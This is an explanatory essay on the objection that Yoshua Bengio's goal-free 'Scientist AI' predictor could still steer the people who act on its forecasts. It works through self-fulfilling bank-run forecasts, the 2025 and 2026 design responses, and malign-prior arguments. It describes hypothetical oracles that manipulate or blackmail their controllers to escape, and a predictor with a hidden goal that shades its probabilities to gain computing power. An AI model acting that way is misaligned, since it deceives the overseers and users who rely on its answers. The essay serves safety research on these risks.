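# The Oracle Manipulation Objection to Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI

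## What the Scientist AI is, and why answering questions can be a way of acting

The Scientist AI is a proposed AI system that would explain data and estimate the probabilities of answers to questions, without having goals or acting in the world. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning, set out the proposal with twelve co-authors in 2025, and LawZero, the research institute he founded, is working on it. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody yet knows how to give safe goals to agents, which are AI systems that plan and act on their own to reach goals. They also argue that a very capable agent with the wrong goals could escape human control for good. They would therefore rather build a system that understands the world and leaves the acting to people.

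The oracle manipulation objection is that this division of labour does not hold. People act on the answers they read, so a system that only answers questions still affects the world, and it might steer its readers. Researchers first raised the objection before the Scientist AI was proposed, against a broader class of systems called oracles.

### Oracles

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions and takes no other action. The *Oracle AI* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The idea is attractive because a system that cannot send emails, move money or run code seems to have few ways of doing damage. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) reviewed methods for controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI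 but remains potentially dangerous.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even a system confined to a perfect box can affect the world through its answers. A capable enough oracle might trick its controllers, feign benevolence, bribe or blackmail them, or give answers whose side effects eventually lead to its release. They mention informal games in which one person played the oracle and another the supervisor, and the oracle's player talked the supervisor into a release surprisingly often. These games are thin evidence, but the argument does not depend on them. Their model assumes the worst case, in which the oracle picks one output from a list, at least one of those outputs would get it released, and release earns the highest possible reward. A system that maximises reward will pick such an output whatever the question was.

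They offered two designs to remove the incentive. The counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody would ever read its answer. The low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers believe to be safe, such as "yes" and "no". But answers that are safe separately can be dangerous together. For example, designers who trust any message of up to five bits might ask two oracles for five bits each and receive a dangerous ten-bit message. This matters for the Scientist AI because its basic output is a single probability. One probability carries very little information, but a user who asks ten thousand questions receives a long message.

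The 2017 model also assumes that the oracle has something to gain from getting out, and Bengio's design is meant to make that assumption false. Without that reward, the model's conclusion does not follow, so applying the objection to a system with no goals requires a different argument.

### A world model and a predictor

The Scientist AI has two parts. The world model takes in observations and generates causal theories that would explain them, giving each theory a weight. The predictor, which Bengio and colleagues call the inference machine, takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X, without composing the answer itself. In a later version of the design, the input is a single statement. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the predictor returns 0.05. The predictor keeps no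 memory between questions, so the same query always gets the same number.

The weights on the theories form what statisticians call a Bayesian posterior. Each weight is the product of two numbers. The prior measures simplicity, and every extra bit in a theory's description halves it. The likelihood is the probability that the theory assigned to the data that people in fact observed. Multiply the two for each theory, rescale so that the weights sum to one, and the result is the posterior. For a theory T with a description of L(T) bits, and data D:

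P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−L(T)) × P(D | T)

The predictor should then return the average of what all the theories imply, each counted according to its weight:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T), summed over all theories T

Suppose a desk lamp flickers on some evenings. One theory is that the bulb is worn out. Another is that the bulb is fine and the building's lift lowers the voltage whenever it runs. The lift theory takes two more bits to write down, so it starts with a weight of 1 and the bulb theory with a weight of 4. Over a week, the lamp flickers only while the lift is moving. That pattern had a probability of 0.1 under the bulb theory and 0.6 under the lift theory. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.4 and 0.6, so the posterior is 40% for the bulb and 60% for the lift. The predictor is then asked whether a new bulb will flicker next week. The chance is 5% if the old bulb was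 the cause and 80% if the lift was, so the predictor returns 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 80%, which is 50%. A system that used only the leading theory would have returned 80%.

Bengio and colleagues see two safety benefits in averaging over theories. It guards against overconfidence, which is dangerous when the question is whether some action will hurt people. Also, any consistent question has exactly one correct probability, so the predictor has no room to choose an answer for its effects. They qualify both benefits. The correct probability depends on the language used to write the theories, and how to choose that language is an open question. No computer can sum over all possible theories, so a neural network has to approximate the result. They expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, but a trained network will never match the ideal exactly.

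### The three pillars of agency

To explain why such a system would not be an agent, Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, though they may be highly intelligent. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others, all else being equal. A chess program has it because it ranks winning above losing. A classifier trained only to fit observed data lacks it, but would gain a preference if engineers artificially gave one class double weight. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

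The design restricts the AI's affordances and goal-directedness without limiting its intelligence. The predictor can only output probabilities, and it is trained to fit a fixed body of data, with no feedback from events in the world. Bengio and his coauthors say that removing just one of these three would prevent most of the dangers, but they restrict two because agency comes in degrees and any one safeguard may fail.

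The restriction on affordances is less secure than the absence of goals. Earlier in the same paper, when discussing rogue agents, Bengio and his co-authors observe that a sandboxed AI system still has some affordances, because it interacts with its human operators. A predictor whose outputs people read has some too. Every use proposed in the paper for the Scientist AI, whether speeding up research, checking the actions of other AI systems or helping to design safer ones, requires somebody to act on its outputs. So a good deal of the safety case has to rest on the absence of goals.

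As of 2026 the project consists of a design, formal arguments and early research at LawZero, so the dispute is mostly about what the design implies. The 2025 plan has a short-term branch, which fine-tunes an existing frontier model to estimate the risks of a request, and a long-term branch, which trains a system from scratch toward the Bayesian posterior. At the time, researchers had tried the relevant methods only on narrow domains, with theories short enough for a network much smaller than a frontier model to generate. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. They pair the predictor, which they call an estimator, with a "generator" that proposes hypotheses and arguments for the estimator to judge. LawZero also reports a mathematical result that bounds the probability of training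 a dangerous predictor, and acknowledges that the assumptions behind the proposal would benefit from empirical stress tests.

### The objection step by step

In its general form the objection runs as follows.

1. People read the system's answers and act on them, so the answers change what happens in the world.
2. On some questions, a different answer would lead readers to do something importantly different.
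3. A system can be designed without goals, do nothing except answer questions, and still give answers whose effects its readers would not have accepted.
4. Therefore, designing a system without goals and confining it to answers does not by itself stop it from steering people into harm.

Bengio and colleagues accept that answering questions can be a way of acting. In discussing how agency might emerge by accident, they write that an oracle "may be viewed as an agent which does (indirectly) interact with its environment", because its answers inform the decisions of users who act. They add that this would be worrying if the system had any goals in the world. They give the example of a system that maximises the long-run accuracy of its predictions, for which making the world more predictable might be a good strategy. They dispute that their own design leaves such openings.

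Two studies from 2026 measured how strongly text alone can move people and got very different results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, that compared AI systems with laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. In the two experiments that included debaters, a conversation with the AI moved attitudes by about 14 percentage points compared with a control conversation, 6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers held the AI to human message length and typing speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. In the fourth experiment, where participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average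 and canvassers raised them by 7. Among people whom the team contacted again five to ten months later, the effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. In the first group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had the unmodified chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

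The results suggest that text can influence people a lot when they deliberately engage with an argument, but hardly at all when a chatbot slips the argument into ordinary use. That is somewhat reassuring about covert steering, at least on political topics where people already hold a view. But in both studies the researchers had set the AI to persuade, so the experiments measure how much influence an AI's text can have without showing what a predictor without goals would write.

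These chatbots also differ from a predictor that returns only a number. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's persuasive advantage mainly to volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, against about 12 when they slowed it down. Since a probability is only one claim, their finding applies more directly to the parts of the 2026 design that produce explanations and arguments, especially since participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. But a single number may influence a decision without persuasion. Someone who asks a trusted system whether a bridge will hold does not have to be argued out of a prior opinion. If the answer is 2%, they close the bridge. Neither experiment tested this kind of reliance, which the Scientist AI is meant to earn.

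An answer's influence can become harmful in three ways. The first is that a forecast can help bring about what it predicts, as when a published election forecast shifts votes. Even if the predictor has no goals and its forecast turns out right, the result depends partly on which forecast it gave. For this case, Bengio and colleagues propose counterfactual queries, which ask what would happen if the answer had no influence on the world.

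Manipulation in the older sense requires a hidden goal. If training produced one, the predictor might return 30% where the evidence supports 20%, because the higher number makes readers more likely to do what serves the goal. In reply, Fornasiere and colleagues develop consequence-invariant training, which never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

Honest answers can also do harm. A burglar who asks whether a certain alarm fails during a power cut gets useful help from an accurate predictor with no goals. Making the predictor more accurate or more neutral would not prevent this harm, since the burglar benefits from both. The proposed remedy is a guardrail, a check that estimates the harm of releasing an answer and withholds the answer if the estimate exceeds a set threshold.

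## Forecasts that change what they predict: the case of a bank run

A prediction is performative if publishing it changes the chance of the event it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this old idea from the social sciences into machine learning. In one of its examples, a lender judges an applicant likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make its event less likely. Police may respond to a forecast of crime in one district by going there, and their presence may deter the crime.

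In 2025, Bengio and colleagues conceded that forecasts which affect their own outcomes create a difficulty even for an oracle that only tries to predict correctly. Several predictions might each come true if the oracle made them, so it could in effect choose which one to give.

### One bank, two correct forecasts

Suppose a widely trusted system publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. (This example and its variants use invented numbers.) If the published chance is below 50%, depositors leave their money in the bank, and it fails with probability 0.10. If the published chance is 50% or higher, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability 0.99.

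If the system publishes 10%, depositors stay and the real chance of failure is 10%. If it publishes 99%, they run and the real chance is 99%. Both forecasts are fixed points, meaning that they are still correct after they affect the outcome. No other forecast is a fixed point. For example, a forecast of 30% leads to a real chance of 10%, and a forecast of 70% leads to a real chance of 99%.

Checking the record afterwards would not expose a system that always published a 99% chance of failure, because about 99 in 100 such banks would fail. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) says that nobody can refute the optimality of such predictors using the data their own predictions produce.

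Now suppose that the designers score the system on how accurate its published forecasts turn out to be. A common measure is squared error. Count the outcome as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, subtract the forecast, and square the difference. The expected error of each fixed point is then:

- Publish 10%: 0.10 × (1 − 0.10)² + 0.90 × (0 − 0.10)² = 0.09
- Publish 99%: 0.99 × (1 − 0.99)² + 0.01 × (0 − 0.99)² = 0.0099

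The forecast that causes the run has about one ninth the expected error of the forecast that doesn't, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than an uncertain survival. A system that chose its forecasts to minimise this error would publish 99%, even if it had no interest in banks or money.

### What accuracy scores reward

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score when they report what they believe. This property depends on the forecast having no effect on the outcome. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), McCarthy stated that assumption explicitly in 1956, and most later work has kept it.

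In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens without it. They also use a bank run as an example, but in theirs the chance of a run rises smoothly with the forecast, and there are fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. They prove that for a yes-or-no event, the best-scoring fixed point is always the highest or the lowest. A score-maximising system would therefore never choose the 60% forecast, even though it is as honest as the other two.

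Their other main result is that the best-scoring forecast is usually not a fixed point. Suppose that depositors react gradually, so that the bank's chance of failure is 15% plus half the published forecast. The only fixed point is 30%, with an expected squared error of 0.21. If the system publishes 0% instead, the real chance of failure is 15% and the expected squared error falls to 0.15. The false forecast calms depositors, which makes failure less likely and the outcome easier to predict, and this gain outweighs the penalty for being wrong. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

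Changing the scoring rule helps only in part. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that some proper scoring rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a true one as the designers like. However, these rules must penalize an error at some probabilities vastly more than the same error at others, and no proper rule can guarantee such closeness when there are three or more outcomes. Others change the setting instead. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits and finds a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, several forecasters advise on a decision and compete so that one can gain only what another loses, which removes their incentive to influence the decision.

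The Scientist AI avoids the incentive more directly, since nobody scores it on how its published forecasts turn out. But there are still two forecasts about the bank that would each come true if published, so something has to determine which one the system releases.

Oesterheld and colleagues examine a training method that treats the current chance of failure as given, moves the forecast to match, and then repeats. If the forecast starts at 20%, banks fail 10% of the time, so it moves to 10% and stays there. If it starts at 60%, it moves to 99%. They suggest that a system trained this way could be safer, since it never selects a fixed point to serve a goal. That seems right about goals, but depositors may still lose their bank because of an arbitrary starting value.

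### The 2025 reply

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues relied on each question having a single correct probability, which would leave no room for a hidden goal to shape events. For cases where the answer might influence the outcome, they proposed counterfactual queries, which work like Armstrong and O'Rorke's counterfactual oracle. The user asks how likely the bank would be to fail if, for instance, someone deleted the answer immediately.

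Asking how likely a run would be if nobody saw the forecast works well for the bank. If depositors stay when they see no forecast, the question has a single answer, 10%, because a forecast of 99% is correct only if people read it. When the system publishes 10%, depositors stay and the forecast is correct.

The counterfactual question supposes that nobody reads the answer, but in reality people do, so the answer can still affect what happens. A weaker bank might have a 55% chance of failing even if every depositor stayed, and the counterfactual answer would then be 55%. Because that is above the 50% mark, publishing it makes depositors run, and the chance of failure rises to 99%. The predictor did not choose 55% to cause the run. A counterfactual query stops the answer from depending on its effect, so the predictor would have returned the same number if depositors never read forecasts.

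Bengio and colleagues add a caveat of their own, which comes from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of Y given X is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of X:

P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

If the data rule out X, both numbers on the right are zero and the ratio is undefined. Suppose the training data record that thousands of depositors read the March forecast, and someone asks in April how likely the bank would have been to fail in March if nobody had read it. Any answer would satisfy the training objective, so the freedom the authors wanted to remove would return. The authors would reject questions whose premise is impossible or extremely improbable, and have a second instance of the system check whether releasing an answer might do harm.

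For a question about next month, the premise that nobody reads the forecast is more plausible, because nothing in the data rules out that someone will delete the answer. But the premise may become less plausible as the system is used. If later training data show that people read nearly every forecast it makes, the predictor will have little evidence about a world in which nobody reads this one.

### Accurate answers about a different world

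Critics of the 2025 design object that counterfactual answers describe a world without the system, where nobody acts on its forecasts. People ask for forecasts in order to act on them, so they don't live in that world. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) makes the related point that people consult an oracle because they want its answers to influence them. The more people trust the forecaster, the more accuracy its counterfactual answers would lose.

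The wording of the question also affects how far the imagined world departs from the real one. Under the 2025 proposal, a question can suppose either that the system does not exist or that it exists but affects nothing. If the system did not exist, its computer chips would do other work and its engineers would have other jobs, with small effects throughout the economy. Supposing only that someone deletes one answer avoids most of these effects, but it still removes the readers' reaction, which is what matters for the bank.

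The error can be large in the reverse case, where predicting a bank's failure helps prevent it. Suppose a bank in serious trouble will fail with probability 0.90 without a government rescue and 0.10 with one. The government rescues the bank if the published chance of failure is 50% or higher, and does nothing if it is lower or if nobody publishes a forecast. The counterfactual answer, which assumes no forecast is published, is 90%. Publishing it triggers the rescue, so the real chance falls to 10% and the forecast is wrong by 80 points.

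No other number would have been right either. Any forecast below 50% makes the real chance 90%, and any forecast of 50% or more makes it 10%, so the reversed bank has no fixed point. The sharp trigger causes this. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a fixed point always exists if the chance of the event changes with the forecast without jumps. Perdomo and colleagues likewise note that nobody can guarantee a stable prediction without assuming that the world's response is reasonably regular.

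Whether the 80-point error matters depends on the reader. A finance minister deciding on a rescue needs to know how likely the bank is to fail without one, so 90% is the right number. The same number would badly mislead a depositor deciding whether to move her savings, because she needs the chance of failure after the government has reacted. A counterfactual forecast would therefore need a clear label that its readers understand.

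The critics also doubt that there is a unique correct probability when the forecast affects the outcome. The two banks support this doubt, at least for the plain question "Will this bank fail?", which has two self-consistent answers for the original bank and none for the reversed one. Bengio and colleagues can reply that the question is incomplete because it doesn't specify the published forecast. "Will this bank fail if the system publishes 10%?" has one answer for each bank. Their uniqueness claim still holds for complete questions, but someone has to decide which number to publish.

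### The 2026 revision: publishing as an intervention

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) builds that complete question into the design. It treats releasing an answer as an intervention, an action that changes the world, and has the predictor estimate what follows. The paper writes interventions in the "do" notation from the study of cause and effect, where do(released answer = 99%) means that someone sets the published number to 99%, for whatever reason.

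Intervening in this way differs from treating a published forecast as evidence, which would lead the predictor to infer from a trusted system's 99% that the bank was probably already in trouble. Under the intervention, the probabilities it assigns to past events stay the same, and only those for later events change. Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching the predictor this distinction by setting up small artificial situations in which a published prediction influences the outcome, and adding the results to the training data. The predictor is not rewarded or penalized for what happens after a real forecast.

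The number that the system releases should then satisfy this condition:

q = Q(y | x, do(released answer = q))

Here y is the event, x is the background information in the question, Q is the predictor's estimate, and q is the number to publish. The published forecast should equal the predictor's estimate of the event after accounting for the publication, which makes q a fixed point of that estimate.

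The scaffold, rather than the predictor, solves this equation. The scaffold is the ordinary program code around the predictor. For the original bank, it could try every whole percentage and would find that 10% and 99% satisfy the equation. It then chooses between them by explicit criteria that people have audited. The proposal allows a criterion that prefers the forecast with the lower predicted chance of a harm the designers have specified. If bank failure counts as such a harm, the scaffold publishes 10%.

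If no number satisfies the condition, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest. For the reversed bank, that number is 50%. The real chance is then 10%, so the forecast is off by 40 percentage points. A forecast of 49% would be off by 41 points, and one of 90% would be off by 80.

The table compares this rule with counterfactual queries for the three banks, assuming that the scaffold always publishes something.

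| Bank | Counterfactual forecast | Forecast under the 2026 rule | Real chance of failure after publishing either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Weaker | 55% | 99% | 99% |
| Reversed | 90% | 50% | 10% |

The 2026 rule is at least as accurate in every row, and for the weaker bank it replaces a 44-point error with a correct forecast. But the last column is the same for both methods. The weaker bank suffers a run either way, because its only fixed point is the forecast that causes one. To leave the chance of failure at 55%, the system would have to withhold the forecast or publish a number below 50%, which would be an underestimate.

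The condition also tests a forecast against the predictor's model of how people will react, which may be wrong. Suppose the government will rescue the reversed bank once the published forecast reaches some threshold, and the predictor treats every threshold between 40% and 60% as equally likely. Its estimate of failure then falls smoothly from 90% to 10% as the published number rises across that range. The estimate equals the published number at 50%, so the scaffold publishes that fixed point. If the government's actual threshold is 50%, the real chance of failure is 10%, and the forecast is 40 points too high even though it satisfied the condition.

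### Who does the steering

The revision leaves the choice to whoever writes the scaffold's criteria. This is largely deliberate, because Bengio and colleagues want any agency at the point of release to be explicit and audited rather than hidden in the predictor. It is an improvement, since an engineer can read, dispute and change a rule written in code, whereas nobody can yet reliably read a preference out of a neural network's weights. It also answers the worry that a purely predictive system would be free to select any self-fulfilling forecast. But the forecast may still steer its readers by a rule they had no part in writing.

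Choosing between forecasts is harder for an election than for the original bank, which almost everyone would rather see survive. Suppose some voters drift toward whichever candidate the forecast favours, so that giving one candidate a 40% chance of winning and giving her a 60% chance would each be correct. Both forecasts satisfy the consistency condition, so it cannot decide between them, and neither can the harm criterion unless the designers have listed one candidate's victory as a harm. Even an arbitrary rule such as "publish the lower number" would affect the election, because her chance of winning would be 20 points lower than if the higher number were published.

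Small choices of this kind can also add up. In a toy example from the 2026 paper, a number moves one step up or down at each moment, and the chance of a step up equals the published forecast if the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore a fixed point. The paper uses the example to examine the predictor's training, but it applies equally to the scaffold. A rule that published a forecast of 75% whenever the number was below 1,000 and 25% whenever it was above would push the number toward 1,000, and each forecast would be correct.

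*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* proposes that an oracle answer with a set of probabilities instead of a single one, so that the scaffold would not have to break ties between self-consistent forecasts. It proves that a self-consistent set always exists, even where no single forecast is consistent. When the answer has no effect on the outcome, the set shrinks to the usual single number. Publishing the set could still do harm, since a depositor who reads that the chance of failure could be 10% or 99% may well decide to withdraw.

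Auditing a criterion also takes more than reading it, because its wording may not show which outcomes it leads to. "Release the number with the smallest inconsistency" doesn't mention outcomes, yet for the reversed bank it leads to a rescue, and only because the government acts at 50%. If the government acted at 55%, a forecast of 54% would be off by 36 points and one of 55% would be off by 45. A scaffold working in whole percentages would therefore publish 54%, the government would do nothing, and the bank would fail with probability 0.90. A criterion that put avoiding harm first would publish 55% or more and prompt the rescue, but it would knowingly release a less accurate forecast. An auditor would have to work through cases like this one to find out which outcomes a criterion leads to, and then decide how much inaccuracy to accept for a rescue.

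## A predictor that shades its answers to steer its readers

Auditors can check the scaffold's rules, but the scaffold uses whatever probabilities the predictor returns. A predictor with a hidden goal could pursue it by shading its answers, that is, by slightly misstating many probabilities to steer readers toward one outcome.

Suppose a government funds every research project that has at least a 50% chance of success. The predictor has a hidden goal of getting more computing power, so it adds 3 percentage points to its estimate for any project that needs new data centres. If 1,000 such projects have true chances spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the government would fund about 30 that it should have rejected, those with true chances between 47% and 50%. This bias would be hard to detect from the results. Of 100 projects the predictor rated at 50%, about 47 would succeed, but chance alone often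 moves that number by 5 in either direction. Distinguishing a 3-point gap from chance would take about 1,100 projects with that rating.

### The safeguards of 2025

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that their training method would give a predictor no incentive to develop such a goal. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for what its actions achieve, so the system can get more reward by changing the world. Training the Scientist AI on a fixed dataset can change only the network's parameters. The predictor would gain nothing by adding 3 points to the data-centre projects, because the funding decisions come later and do not affect the training objective.

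The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to pursue a plan over months and would stop it from adjusting its answers to what a reader heard last week. But the shading in the funding example would still work, because "add 3 points if the project needs data centres" is a fixed rule that needs no memory. Bengio and colleagues concede that a hidden agent might work out its situation from clues in a question, so they suggest leaving the AI itself out of questions or stipulating that it has no effect on the world.

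Another argument is that the prior gives less weight to theories that encode a hidden agenda, which limits their effect on the predictor's average even if they fit the data. The prior halves a theory's weight for every extra bit, so 10 bits of instructions for an agent would cut the weight by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, and 20 bits would cut it by a factor of about a million. Bengio and colleagues expect a second penalty. Computing power is limited, so computation used to plan a takeover would be unavailable for prediction, and the theory would fit the data less well.

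### Simple theories that contain schemers

The length penalty works only if a theory needs extra text to contain an agent. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2016 that a theory may not need any. His argument concerns the Solomonoff prior, an idealised prior that covers every possible computer program and favours short ones, much as the Scientist AI's prior favours short theories.

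*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the steps. A very short program can specify a whole universe. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few rules, takes very few bits to write down but produces complex behaviour. In some of these universes, agents with preferences would probably evolve. They would add nothing to the program's length, because they arise when it runs. If they worked out that somebody was using the prior to make predictions, they could alter what their universe outputs so that the predictions served them. Treated as a theory, such a program would match every past observation, keep its weight, and then give a false probability on a question that mattered to the agents.

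Some researchers doubt that this is an attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) explains that he used to be sceptical because, if sound reasoning gives real weight to the possibility that we live in a simulation whose makers will interfere, we should take that possibility seriously too. He has since partly changed his mind.

The limit on computing power is a better defence here than the penalty on length. Simulating a universe until agents evolve would take far more computing than any network has, and Bengio and colleagues expect a trained network to favour theories that need little computing. But they also want the network to approach the ideal posterior as computing power grows, so this protection would weaken as the system improved.

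In 2026, Bengio and colleagues replied that a posterior can contain theories about malicious agents without itself being a malicious agent. If such a theory came to dominate the posterior, users could discover it by asking the predictor to explain its data. The theory would also make the system more cautious, because predicting an agent's harmful acts raises the estimated risk of releasing an answer. This reply works when the theory places the agent in our world, as with a fraudster whose thefts it predicts. It works less well for Christiano's agents, who choose their theory's outputs and would choose a low probability of harm. The 2026 design also requires future events to follow causal mechanisms that operated in the past. This excludes a theory whose laws change on the day of release, but agents can wait for an important question without any change in the laws.

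### Consequence-invariant training

Bengio and colleagues also turned the fixed objective of 2025 into a broader rule, consequence-invariant training. Training may not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor for the effects its answers have on the world, whether those effects are real, expected or merely desired. For example, developers would break the rule if they released ten versions of a network and kept the one whose forecasts came true most often, since a forecast can come true by changing the world. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio adds that training must not optimise for future prediction errors either. Otherwise, training could favour biased answers that lead engineers to give the system more computing power.

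The predictor still learns to answer questions about consequences, including the consequences of its own answers. Training scores it on how close its answers are to the posterior, regardless of whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. Fornasiere and colleagues describe accurately evaluating such "what if you answered q" questions as an open problem.

The mathematical version of the rule uses swaps between possible futures. A permitted swap leaves the past untouched and preserves every probability under the prior. One such swap exchanges each future in which a certain fair coin lands heads with the matching future in which it lands tails. If σ stands for the swap, a predictor Q is consequence-invariant when

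Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every permitted swap, where σx and σy are the question and the answer after the swap. A predictor that gives heads and tails 50% each satisfies this for the coin, and one that gives heads 60% does not. Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior satisfies it for all permitted swaps. They do not demand the same of a half-trained network, whose errors will almost certainly break some of these symmetries. They require only that each training step treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. They acknowledge that this is difficult to test from a system's behaviour, and that the exact relationship between the plain rule and the mathematical one needs more work.

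Invariance can prevent the kind of steering possible in the earlier example, where a number moves up or down and any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 makes itself true. If the number starts at zero, a predictor with a hidden goal of moving it to +10 could answer 3/4 whenever the number was below 10 and 1/4 whenever it was above.

An invariant predictor cannot do this. Exchanging every step up with a step down turns position z into −z and leaves the prior unchanged, so the predictor must satisfy

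Q(up | z) = 1 − Q(up | −z)

If the predictor answers 3/4 at +5, it must answer 1/4 at −5 and 1/2 at zero. To steer the number to +10 from all three positions, it would have to answer 3/4 at each.

Bengio and colleagues point out two limits to this symmetry. An invariant predictor may still push the number back to zero from both sides, because zero is its own mirror image. By the same reasoning, it could drive the number to either +10 or −10, as long as which one was random. In an election with two evenly matched candidates, this kind of symmetry would stop a predictor from favouring either candidate, but the predictor could still make a landslide more likely.

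The protection also depends on how many such symmetries the world has, and on whether the predictor's questions can express them. In a variant of the example, the number moves around a ring from a random starting point. Every rotation is then a symmetry, so an invariant predictor cannot favour any position. Real decisions have fewer symmetries. A future in which the government funds 30 extra data-centre projects has no obvious counterpart that is equally likely and otherwise the same, and without a counterpart the condition does not constrain the answer. The paper calls this caveat critical but does not analyse it.

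### The safety theorem

Since a network may break these symmetries during training, Bengio and colleagues also need to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous one. They call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even behind the guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm too far above those under a system that never answers. Their theorem states that, at any step of training,

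P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both factors compare predictors with about the same loss, which is the training objective's measure of how far a predictor's answers are from the posterior. If randomly initialised networks are sorted into narrow bands by loss, R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad limits how many times training can multiply the dangerous fraction in any band. If no band had more than one dangerous network per billion before training, and training multiplied that fraction by at most 1,000, the bound would be one in a million.

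Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because the harms they have in mind require many errors that fit together. They imagine a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 initially healthy users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 critical replies for each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is

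(10^−2)^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Independence means that a predictor that makes one error is no more likely to make the next. The paper gives the figure as an illustration, and its theorem does not assume independence. A neural network uses the same parameters for every answer, so its errors often share a cause. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 has learned to treat a user's growing dependence on the chatbot as a sign of recovery, and so approves all 10,000 replies. The dangerous fraction is then at least 10^−3, even if each individual error still occurs in only 1% of predictors.

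A hidden goal would also be a shared cause, since it would produce matching errors wherever they served the goal. So the calculation is least informative about the predictors the objection concerns. For those, R_shell depends on how often a random network has a harmful goal, not on how many errors the goal requires. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a random network is unlikely to have a persistent goal, because pursuing one takes many coordinated choices. That is plausible for random networks in general, but R_shell also covers the very rare ones that happen to predict well, and nobody knows how many of those have goals. An appendix to the 2026 paper acknowledges a related problem, which is that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors correspond to changes in a predictor that hardly affect its loss.

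In his talk, Bengio makes a similar estimate for the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good and winning takes about 100 good moves, random play wins with probability 10^−200. Trained Go programs still win routinely, because training rewards winning and so builds a single skill that produces all the good moves. The safety case therefore depends heavily on whether training could build a skill for steering people without rewarding steering.

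### Whether training could favour dangerous predictors

In the theorem, the answer to that question depends on C_bad. The proof takes only a few lines. In each band, the dangerous fraction before training is at most R_shell, and the fraction after training is at most C_bad times the fraction before. Averaging over the bands gives the bound. Bengio and colleagues assume that a finite C_bad exists and argue informally that it should be small. They describe the rest as algebra and say that neither C_bad nor R_shell can be computed directly in practice. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise presents the result as a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

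*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that Bengio and co-authors' earlier bound on harm relies on a condition that nobody can enforce without already having what the guarantee was supposed to provide. It finds the same problem in the 2025 argument that the system would have no goals. The criticism also applies to the new theorem, because anyone who could show that C_bad was small would already have shown most of what people want to know about the training.

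Critics of the 2025 design worried that selecting for accuracy might itself produce an agent. A network that plans internally might predict strategic people better than one that doesn't, so training could favour it even if it took no account of consequences. If the network acquired a goal along with the planning, the goal could persist as long as it reduced accuracy only slightly.

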